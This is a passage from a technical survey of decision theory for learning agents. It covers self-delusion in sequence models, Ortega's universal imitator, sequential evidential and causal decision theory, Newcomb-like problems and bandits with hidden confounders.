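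Determinism is sufficient but not necessary, because the equation from which Ortega and Braun derive their condition requires only that the actions taken have the same probability under every hypothesis, as they do in AIXI's posterior. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, relies on this weaker requirement and warns that recorded data may violate it if the demonstrator knew something about the task that was not recorded.

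### Sequence models and self-delusion

Records of human behaviour nearly always leave something out. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, showed how this affects sequence models. These models learn from transcripts to predict the next symbol, and can then generate behaviour by producing the symbols they predict.

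The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the expert's choice and its result but not what the expert knew. The model predicts new records as well as anyone could. It assigns probability 0.5 to the expert opening each box, and probability 1 to the opened box containing the prize. When the model has to play, it opens a box at random and still assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although its real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

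The do-operator gives the correct answer of 0.5, but only with the right causal graph. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the records would look the same, but the correct answer would be 1. As with the barometer, the designer has to supply the direction of the causal arrow.

In a longer example, one of five levers gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that conditions on its own pulls multiplies the odds that the pulled lever is the best, relative to any other lever, by six. A missing reward divides those odds by only three, so every unrewarded pull doubles them. In three runs of twenty rounds, the conditioning agent settled on a bad lever twice, while an agent that treated its pulls as interventions found the best lever every time. Three runs only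 illustrate the effect, which the arithmetic explains.

The same mistake can occur in language models, which predict each word from both the user's words and their own earlier ones. The 2021 report opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. The people who wrote the training text usually had a reason for what they wrote, so a model that treats its own sentence the same way takes it as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. To avoid this, the model would have to leave out the probability of its own words, but keep the probability of the customer's, when it infers what the customer knows or wants. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the observations reveal the hidden facts, and large where they are ambiguous and the model can't get more.

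The report extends the argument to methods that specify a desired result, such as a high score, and let a model predict the actions that would accompany it. The agent chose the desired result, so that result, like an action, is not evidence about the task.

Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train the right behaviour into a model. In "factual teaching", used for percepts, the model predicts the next percept and receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the actual one. In "counterfactual teaching", used for actions, the model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that choice. A sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the experts' action probabilities given do(its own past actions).

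This needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and takes part in the training. Recordings are not enough. If the expert opened box 1 and the agent in training opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 comes from a game with the prize in a different place. Adding more recordings doesn't help, because the expert's actions in each one depend on what that expert knew. The report leaves the problem open and suggests that any solution will need assumptions about the hidden variables.

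*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the delusion as a case of hidden confounding in imitation learning and groups it with "causal confusion", in which an imitator picks up the wrong cue. In the usual example, a dashboard light comes on when a driver brakes for a hazard on the road, and an imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is already on. One framework can describe both problems, but they have different remedies. The braking imitator has learned a bad rule, while the model in the box game has learned the expert's behaviour perfectly and goes wrong only when it treats its own choice as the expert's.

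Suwandi shows that a learned model can fail even if it handles the agent's actions correctly, because training, like Hutter's convergence result, covers only the actions that occur. If the training policy took some action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, the model's error, measured by relative entropy, can be up to 100 times as large as in training. A planner makes this worse because it favors actions whose value the model overestimates.

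### A universal imitator

The control rule requires a designer who can supply an expert for every environment. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega removes this requirement. The hypotheses are programs that write complete transcripts, actions and percepts alike, and shorter programs get more weight. No program comes divided into a policy and an environment. The agent updates the weights from percepts alone, as in the control rule, and Ortega calls the result the intervention posterior:

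w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · νₚ(e₁ | a₁) · νₚ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The agent then draws a program according to these weights and writes what that program would write next.

This creates a problem that the control rule avoided by tying each expert to an environment. Two programs may predict the same percepts but choose different actions. For example, one may simulate the lamp and press the button, while another simulates the same lamp and waits. The agent cannot tell these programs apart by acting, because its own actions are not evidence.

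Other people's actions can separate them, because when someone else presses the button, the agent receives this as a percept and can learn from it. Suppose a transcript lists French words, each followed by its English translation. The world supplies most of the translations, and the agent sometimes has to fill one in. Programs that can translate gain weight from the translations the agent sees.

Even this is not enough if the agent can tell in advance whether it or the world will fill a slot. A program might translate correctly when the world fills the slot and write nonsense when the agent does, and it would still predict every observed translation perfectly. Ortega therefore introduces a gate that determines which of them fills each slot, with the result hidden until the agent has settled on what it would write, so the agent has to use the same rule for slots it will observe and slots it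 will fill.

The target in each slot is what the world would have written there. Ortega's theorem concerns the relative entropy between the target's distribution and the agent's, in expectation and added up over all the slots the agent fills. If μ is the program that generates the world's text, the total is at most

r × (−ln w(μ))

where r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent rather than the world gets a slot. For a 100-bit program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, −ln w(μ) is about 69. If the agent fills a quarter of the slots, the odds are 1/3 and the bound is about 23. When there is exactly one right answer in every slot, this also limits the expected number of wrong answers, so the agent makes at most about 23 mistakes on average in an infinitely long interaction. If it fills three-quarters of the slots, the limit rises to about 208.

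The proof first bounds the mixture's total disadvantage on the text the agent observes. Whenever the true program predicts that text better than the mixture does, the program's share of the total weight rises, but this share starts at w(μ) and can't exceed 1. With the random gate, the slots the agent fills are on average no harder than the ones it observes, so the result also holds for them.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

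- A single program in the agent's class generates the world's text, and its probabilities add up to one. This is the grain of truth.
- The gate flips a coin for each slot. The coin's bias may depend on the visible history, but the outcome must be independent of what the world would write in that slot.
- Nothing reveals the outcome before the agent commits itself, and whoever gets the slot keeps it until the action is complete.
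- The agent fills infinitely many slots, and its odds of getting one stay below a fixed limit.
- The agent can draw samples from the universal mixture, which no computer can do exactly.

The coin serves the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial. If the world translated the easy words and left the hard ones to the agent, success on the easy words would be little evidence of success on the hard ones. A marker that appeared only before the agent's own slots would also remove the guarantee. Ortega's construction therefore resolves the 2021 report's question about learning from demonstrations only for an interface that mixes observed and demanded actions at random. A fixed collection of recordings does not meet this condition.

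### How the imitator differs from AIXI

| | AIXI | Ortega's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Environments that take actions as inputs | Programs that write whole transcripts |
| Evidence | Percepts | Percepts |
| Next action | The one with the highest expected reward | A draw from the predicted continuation |
| Role of reward | Defines the goal | One kind of percept among others |
| Guarantee | Highest expected reward under its mixture | Limited total divergence from what the world would have written |

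The two agents make similar predictions about percepts. Adding a short rule for the actions, such as tossing a coin, turns any program for an environment into a program for transcripts. Once the agent ignores the action probabilities, that rule does not affect what it learns about the environment. Treating actions as interventions therefore makes a joint model roughly equivalent to the one AIXI starts with. AIXI achieves this through the format of its hypotheses, while Ortega's agent uses its update rule, which *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, a web page on Ortega's work, calls an "accounting trick". Both agents need a reliable record of which symbols they wrote themselves.

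The agents differ much more in what they do with their predictions. Suppose the world always pulls the left of two levers in the slots it fills. Ortega's agent will learn to pull the left lever, even if AIXI's prior would make the right one worth trying. If the world's text shows people choosing whatever maximizes a stated reward, Ortega's agent will learn to do that too, since the theorem covers any computable rule for completing the slots. Ortega doesn't claim that the agent earns optimal reward or is safe. The theorem limits how far the agent strays from the world's example, so an agent that closely follows a harmful example still satisfies that limit.

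## Sequential choice when the world predicts the agent, 2015 to 2021

AIXI and Ortega's imitator ignore the probability of their own actions. This is safe as long as the world can influence those actions only through the visible history. A predictor that has read the agent's program breaks this condition, because its prediction is correlated with the agent's next action even given the history. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues asked how an agent following EDT or CDT should plan over many steps if it knows about such a correlation. Earlier work on the two theories had mostly considered single choices.

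### A model with a hidden state

Their agent has a joint model μ of a hidden state s, its own actions and its percepts. For two steps, the model is the product

μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

Unlike an AIXI environment, this model has a factor for every action, and each of these factors includes the hidden state s. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. In the kitten problem, s is whether the agent has the parasite, and μ(a | s) is how often infected and healthy agents pet kittens.

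The probabilities μ(a | s) are separate from the agent's policy, which is deterministic. The model must give every action a positive probability in every hidden state, or the agent couldn't condition on an action it was considering. In the notes to their code for the paper, Leike and Everitt describe these probabilities as partial information about the agent, or as what other agents believe about it. They add that the agent must be uncertain about what the environment knows, because an agent that knew its own predicted action could do something else.

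The agent lives for a fixed number of steps and adds up its utilities. After history h and action a, a policy has the value

V(ha) = Σₑ (probability of e) × (u(e) + V(hae))

The agent may only plan on actions that it will still prefer when the time comes. The three theories differ in the probability they use for the next percept e:

- Action-evidential: μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)
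- Policy-evidential: μ(e | h, π) = Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)
- Causal: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

In the policy-evidential formula, π stands for all the actions that the policy prescribes from now until the end of the agent's life. The action-evidential and causal formulas differ only in the agent's belief about the hidden state, as they do for a single choice.

EDT has two sequential forms because an agent can treat as evidence either its next action alone or its later planned actions too. Everitt and colleagues conclude that CDT has only one, because also intervening on the later actions gives the same prediction for e as intervening on the next action alone. Intervening on the later actions deletes their factors, and the factors for the later percepts then sum to 1.

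Their proof concerns the next percept and doesn't show how the agent should treat an action after taking it. In their causal theory, past actions are part of the history h, and the agent conditions on h. The theory therefore treats an action as an intervention while the agent is choosing it and as evidence from the next step on. AIXI and the Bayesian control rule never treat past actions as evidence. In the earlier case where a hidden state pushed the agent towards action 1, the sequential causal agent would agree with the informed observer, not with AIXI, once the reward had arrived. A second causal theory treats all past actions as interventions. None of Everitt and colleagues' examples distinguishes the two theories, because in their two-step problems the first action is equally likely in every hidden state.

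### Newcomb's problem and the kitten

Suppose the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. EDT then gives these values:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

CDT keeps the probability of a full box at 0.5:

One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000

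EDT prefers one box as long as the predictor's error rate is below 49.95%, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this form are therefore fairly common, for example when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy.

Two variations add an earlier step. In one, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The action-evidential value of looking is $501,000 and that of taking one box unseen is $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid free information. In the other variation, the agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs because the contract raises its value from $501,000 to $700,000.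 Evidential agents refuse because they expect to take one box anyway.

The two evidential theories recommend different actions in the sequential toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have the parasite. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and prevents any illness. Without the doctor, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten and falls ill later. A healthy agent always meets the kitten. Illness lowers utility by 10. Petting the kitten raises it by 1, and 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet it.

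| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −6.1 | −6.9 | −4.4 |
| No doctor, don't pet | −4.3 | −3.5 | −5 |

Only the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent knows it would not pet a kitten and takes this as evidence that it is healthy.

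The formula doesn't quite support this explanation. It conditions on the agent's real actions matching the policy, and an agent that falls ill at once never meets the kitten. The result depends on how the model fills in that agent's missing second action. Every history must contain two actions, so the model adds an empty one with two possible labels, each with probability 1/2. Only one label matches the policy, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once and lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.35. With only one possible label, that probability would be 0.51, the value of skipping the doctor and not petting would be −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

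The decisions in all five problems are as follows:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

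Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By this standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT in the kitten problems, so they accept neither as the final answer.

### Merging the hidden states

One can turn any of these models into a model with a single hidden state s₀ by adding up the old probabilities:

μ′(s₀, h) = Σₛ μ(s, h)

After every history, each action and percept has the same probability as before. Both evidential theories use only these probabilities, so their choices stay the same. But CDT now agrees with action-evidential theory, because only one hidden state remains to have beliefs about.

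In Newcomb's problem, the merged model has no variable for the content of the box. It includes only the probability of receiving the million, which is 0.99 after taking one box and 0.01 after taking both. Intervening on the choice does not change these probabilities, so a CDT agent calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box. In the merged kitten problem, a CDT agent does not pet the kitten.

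A causal decision theorist will object that the merged model is false, because taking one box doesn't put money into it. This objection relies on knowing how the boxes were filled, which no record of people's choices and winnings shows. Everitt and colleagues write that the modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which counts as chance in the environment, and that finding a general principle for this is an open problem. CDT therefore needs structure beyond the probabilities in the data, which are all that EDT needs.

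An experiment could sometimes supply the causal structure. If people let a coin choose for them, and the predictor can't foresee how it lands, the million will be there equally often after either choice, which refutes the merged model. Without such an experiment, AIXI may adopt the merged model, because that model has the same form as one of AIXI's environments. If AIXI plays many rounds, tries both options and finds the million after 99% of its one-box choices, it will come to favour this environment and take one box.

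### What a predictor can do with an agent's beliefs

EDT avoids the choice of hidden states, but it needs probabilities for the agent's own actions. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) shows how a predictor can exploit these probabilities. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that chooses. The belief-forming part uses conditional probabilities without a do-operator. It classifies an option as bad if another option has a higher conditional expected reward, and it gives every option a positive probability so that these expectations are all defined.

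Hoang proved that for any number n of options, there is a problem in which the belief-forming part must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to the agent choosing badly. The proof uses n boxes and a predictor with the same data and prior as the agent. The predictor calculates the probability the agent gives to taking each box. At least one box must have a probability of 1/n or less, and the predictor puts a prize in the first such box. With three boxes and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prize goes into the second. The agent can work this out too, but it still gives a probability of 0.7 to taking one of the others. If it were confident of taking the second box, the predictor would have put the prize in a different one.

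The theorem limits how well the agent can expect to do, but its actual results could be better. The choosing part could find the prize every time, as long as the belief-forming part, and hence the predictor, didn't know how it chose.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's environments respond only to its actions, so the reward for an action can't depend on how probable the action was. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic, since other systems in the real world could analyse the agent and act on what they find.

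A second theorem determines when a purely Bayesian agent prefers one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has the same prior as the agent and all of its data, and perhaps more. It fills the opaque box with probability ω, its own estimate of the chance that the agent will take one box. If the agent gives this a probability p, and its uncertainty about ω has variance σ², then

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) = σ² / (p(1 − p))

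The agent prefers one box if this is at least 0.001, the ratio of the thousand dollars to the million. When p is 0.5, an ω that is 0.484 or 0.516 with equal probability is enough. If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, σ² is zero and the agent prefers both boxes, as in the tickle defence.

### What learners settle on

Everitt and colleagues give their agents an accurate model of the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards without any such model. These agents estimate the reward for each action and, as they learn, pick the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

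Their motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, and the careful days turn out better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers cut them off. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, which gives no information about the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

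In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability q of taking one box, and predicts one box with probability q. If it predicts one box, it puts 10 in the opaque box. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The expected reward is 10q for taking one box and 10q + 5 for taking both, so the learner moves towards taking both. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5q, so the learner ends up with 5, half of what it would get by always taking one box.

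Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, then every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. When the agent's policy affects the rewards, a ratifiable policy need not be optimal. For example, suppose two copies of a policy each choose a or b, and receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing b is ratifiable, even though always choosing a gives a higher reward.

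A learner that stops exploring only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so a learner that begins by taking one box and never tries taking both may keep taking one box. Not exploring prevents a loss here, whereas in the two-lever example the agent missed half the available reward because it didn't explore.

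The learner's choice also depends on what the predictor can foresee. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not the outcome of each random draw. Exploratory actions are then like the coin tosses described above, and the learner discovers that taking both boxes yields more reward whatever the prediction. If the predictor instead foresees the action with fixed accuracy, each action has a fixed average reward, and the same learner will find that taking one box yields more. It learns this without being given a causal model or a decision theory.

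In the appointment with Death, suppose the agent gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to each city half the time. A learner that takes its highest-rated action except on rare exploratory steps can't do this, so its policy never converges. Learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates can do better. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, they reach the optimal policy of going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time if they reduce their randomness slowly enough.

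Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which even these smoother learners almost surely fail to converge. A ratifiable policy exists, as it does whenever rewards vary continuously with the policy, but learners that come close to it tend to move away again. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent copied the agent's policy, and a loss was penalized ten times as much as a win was rewarded. Learners that mostly took their highest-rated move cycled between moves for longer and longer periods.

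The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer who calculates the expected value of each action. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that value, and in some situations the overseer's theory, rather than the agent's own, describes the agent's behaviour.

### Arguments from sure losses

Defenders of CDT don't accept winnings in Newcomb's problem as a test of rationality. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz points out that the predictor offers evidential agents a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and causal agents a choice between nothing and $1,000. Arif Ahmed's sequential argument avoids this reply by comparing results separately for each possible prediction.

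Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* objects that CDT ignores what an act indicates about the world until the agent has chosen it, and then uses that information in later decisions. The argument for taking both boxes rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* argues that anyone who accepts this principle must also accept it for sequences of choices.

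Schwarz describes a variant of one of Ahmed's cases, simplified here. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and the transparent box contains $1. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
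|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $26 | $26 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $176 | −$24 |

Everitt and colleagues' causal agent takes both boxes for the extra dollar. It then treats its choice as evidence, becomes confident that the prediction was right, and bets that it was. Whatever the prediction was, the agent ends up with $26, while taking one box and betting "wrong" would have brought $75. With a $50 entry charge, it would lose $24 for certain.

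An evidential agent takes one box, bets "right" and nearly always gets $125. But its choices together also violate the principle, since taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $51 more under either prediction. The case is therefore a problem for those who use the principle to defend two-boxing, and evidentialists have to reject the principle altogether.

A causal agent could avoid the $26 if, like AIXI, it never treated its past actions as evidence. Such an agent takes both boxes and bets "wrong" if it considers the two predictions equally likely throughout. No other sequence is better under both predictions, but against an accurate predictor the agent loses $24 almost every time.

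Schwarz defends CDT differently. Suppose you are sure you will take one box, and therefore sure that the predictor foresaw this. You also know that you will bet "right" after either choice. You would then get $26 by taking both boxes and $125 by taking one, so CDT supports your intention to take one box. If you are instead sure you will take both boxes, CDT supports that intention in the same way. Schwarz thinks you should arguably settle on the better of the two intentions.

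In another case, from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, you choose one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a fixed cycle. The predictor leaves the box you will end up with empty, puts $100 in the one after it, and puts a bill for $100 in the one before it. Whatever the prediction, swapping leaves you $40 better off than keeping your box. CDT therefore recommends swapping every time, so you pay $60 and end up with an empty box. Gallow still argues that causalists can escape the charge of irrationality with a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

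Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a sequence in which the loss is certain. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a sequential case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind such charges of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces the same problem. If that is right, we can't choose between EDT and CDT on the basis of sure losses alone.

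### Choosing a policy or an algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reject both theories in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using cases of blackmail. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly, asks it for $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. When the request arrives, EDT recommends paying, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. On average, an AI that pays loses $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

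A CDT agent refuses here but gives in to a different threat. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein's first remedy is for the agent to choose a policy in advance and follow it whatever it observes. Refusing is the better policy because it keeps the researcher from releasing the virus. But this remedy isn't enough if the researcher predicts the AI's behavior from a copy of its original program. The AI's present choice of policy has no causal effect on that copy, so a causal agent still sees no reason to refuse.

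Their second remedy is to intervene on the output of the decision algorithm instead of the physical act. If the researcher predicts by running the same algorithm, changing its output changes the prediction too. *Functional Decision Theory* develops this idea and arrives at an unusual pair of recommendations. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the algorithm determines both the prediction and the choice. It smokes in the smoking-lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't depend on the algorithm's output.

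This approach needs a substitute for the causal graph. To evaluate an action that a deterministic algorithm won't choose, the agent has to know what else would be true if the algorithm did choose it, even though that choice is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein admit that no fully satisfactory account of such "logical counterfactuals" exists, and Everitt and colleagues likewise call a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment an open problem.

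Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, lets the environment depend on the agent's policy. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. If one lever pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent pulls the second because its probability of paying is at least 0.4.

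Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 1 (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is optimal. But the researchers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule by which the prediction depended on its policy, so it did not have to learn how its choice was connected to the contents of the box.

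## Hidden common causes and counterfactual questions, from 2015

An agent's action can be correlated with its reward even when nobody is trying to predict the agent, if a hidden fact, called an unobserved confounder, influences both. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) used the example of a dishonest casino to argue that standard bandit algorithms can miss much of the available reward when there is such a confounder.

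### A casino that exploits habits

The casino has two slot machines with lights that sometimes blink. Without realizing it, sober gamblers head for machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. The machines sense whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning accordingly. In the table, an asterisk marks the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

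| | Sober, steady | Sober, blinking | Drunk, steady | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The four columns are equally likely, which gives these chances of winning:

Following the inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15

Playing a machine at random: 0.30, since each row averages 0.30

Going against the inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45

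The law requires a payout rate of 30%. Inspectors test this by assigning gamblers to machines at random, and the casino passes, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

A standard bandit algorithm is in the same position as the inspectors. It estimates P(win | do(machine)), which is 0.30 for both machines, so it does no better than a coin toss. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that the agent should notice which machine x it is about to play, and then choose the machine a with the highest value of

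P(win if it played a | it was about to play x)

When a differs from x, this is a counterfactual quantity, because it concerns people who were about to do something else. With only two machines, one can calculate it without recording anyone's intentions. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors send to machine 2 were inclined to play it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. The whole group wins 30% of the time, so the other half must win 45% of the time. With three or more machines, there are too many unknowns for this calculation, and the agent has to experiment separately with each intention.

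In a second game, machine 1 looks better when gamblers choose for themselves, since it pays out 40% of the time and machine 2 only 15%. When machines are assigned at random, machine 2 looks better, by 37.5% to 35%. Neither machine is best for everyone, and gamblers again win 45% of the time by playing the machine they are not inclined to choose.

In simulations of the casino, ordinary Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times per thousand plays than the best possible choices would have. The shortfall was 11 for a version that treated the inclination as an extra observation, and 1 for the causal algorithm. But the causal algorithm started with records of how gamblers fare when they follow their inclinations. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested that the version with the extra observation would do at least as well if it had the same records. Bareinboim and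 colleagues agreed that an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem by treating the intention as context, and called this the essence of their proposal.

### AIXI in the casino

AIXI chooses from its history alone, so lights it can't see don't affect its choice. If the sensors classify it as drunk at random half the time, it will win 30% of its games and correctly learn that the machines are equally good. It can't reach 45%, because its history contains no information about the hidden state.

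Suppose AIXI plays the second game through a robot with a faulty arm. In half the rounds, the arm ignores AIXI's command and pulls the machine that a gambler would have been inclined to play. The history records which machine the arm pulled. If AIXI always commands machine 1, the recorded pulls of machine 1 win about 37% of the time and those of machine 2 win 15%. If it always commands machine 2, machine 1 wins 40% and machine 2 wins 30%. Machine 1 looks better in both cases, so AIXI will come to prefer it. Yet commanding machine 2 wins 32.5% of all rounds, while commanding machine 1 wins only 31.25%. Recording the command instead of the movement fixes this, as it did for the robot arm that the wind moved.

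The case is different if the inclination is visible. Say AIXI chooses machines on behalf of a gambler, and a camera shows which machine the gambler is walking towards. This is now a percept, so AIXI can learn a separate win rate for each combination of inclination and choice. It will send the gambler to the other machine and win 45% of the time. It doesn't need the concept of a counterfactual to do this, since

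P(win if it played a | about to play x) = P(win | do(a), percept x)

The left side mentions two different choices of machine, but they happen at different times. The gambler forms an intention, and then AIXI acts.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, since an agent that sees the intention can always disregard it. The two policies are equally good if no hidden factor affects both the intention and the reward. For decisions over many steps, they add the intention to the state, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process that standard planning methods can solve. In their example of a shop that must decide when to restock, following the manager's intention has an expected reward of 0.1 per step and doing the opposite has 0.9, so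 a system that replaced the manager entirely would lose the useful information in that intention.

### Learning from other people's choices

AIXI could also watch other gamblers before playing. It would receive a log of their choices and winnings as percepts, so it would treat their choices, unlike its own, as evidence about hidden facts. But the log wouldn't show what would happen if AIXI played.

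Suppose AIXI has watched thousands of gamblers win 15% of the time on each machine. Perhaps everyone would win 15% of the time, or perhaps the machines exploit gamblers' habits and AIXI would win 30%. Both hypotheses predict these observations equally well, so their relative weights depend on the prior, which probably favours the simpler hypothesis that everyone wins 15%.

The log does limit the possible answers. Half the gamblers were inclined to play machine 1, and they won 15% of the time. The log has no record of the other half playing it, so their win rate on it could be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of winning if everyone had to play machine 1 is therefore between 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.575, and watching more gamblers doesn't narrow this range.

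AIXI can learn more by playing. If it wins 30% of its games, each game gives it about 0.10 bits of evidence on average that the machines exploit habits. Even if that hypothesis needs a program 10 bits longer, about a hundred games will make up the difference. But AIXI may not play that many, because if a third machine reliably pays 20%, AIXI may infer from the log that the other two are worse and never try them, as in the problem of the two levers.

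A learner that has only the log can't run this test. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that if the data omit a factor that influenced both actions and rewards, they generally don't determine an action's effect without further assumptions. A recorded signal correlated with the missing factor may help. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this in a simulation where a doctor chooses doses based on the patient's sensitivity, which the data omit. A learner that used such a signal did better than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew as the doctor's choices depended more on sensitivity. But someone must first judge whether the signal is suitable, because the data alone can't show this.

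### Bayes' rule instead of the do-operator

In *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde (2019) use data on 850 patients to show why this judgement matters. The table shows how many patients with and without a feature Z recovered.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without Z | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Patients with Z | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
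| All patients | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

Treatment B did better in both groups, but A did better overall. If Z is a condition that patients had before treatment and that influenced which treatment they got, one should compare the treatments within each group. Giving everyone A would then cure about 44% of patients, and giving everyone B about 64%. If Z is instead an effect of the treatment, the overall figures are the right ones to compare, and A is slightly better. So the same data support opposite recommendations, depending on the causal graph.

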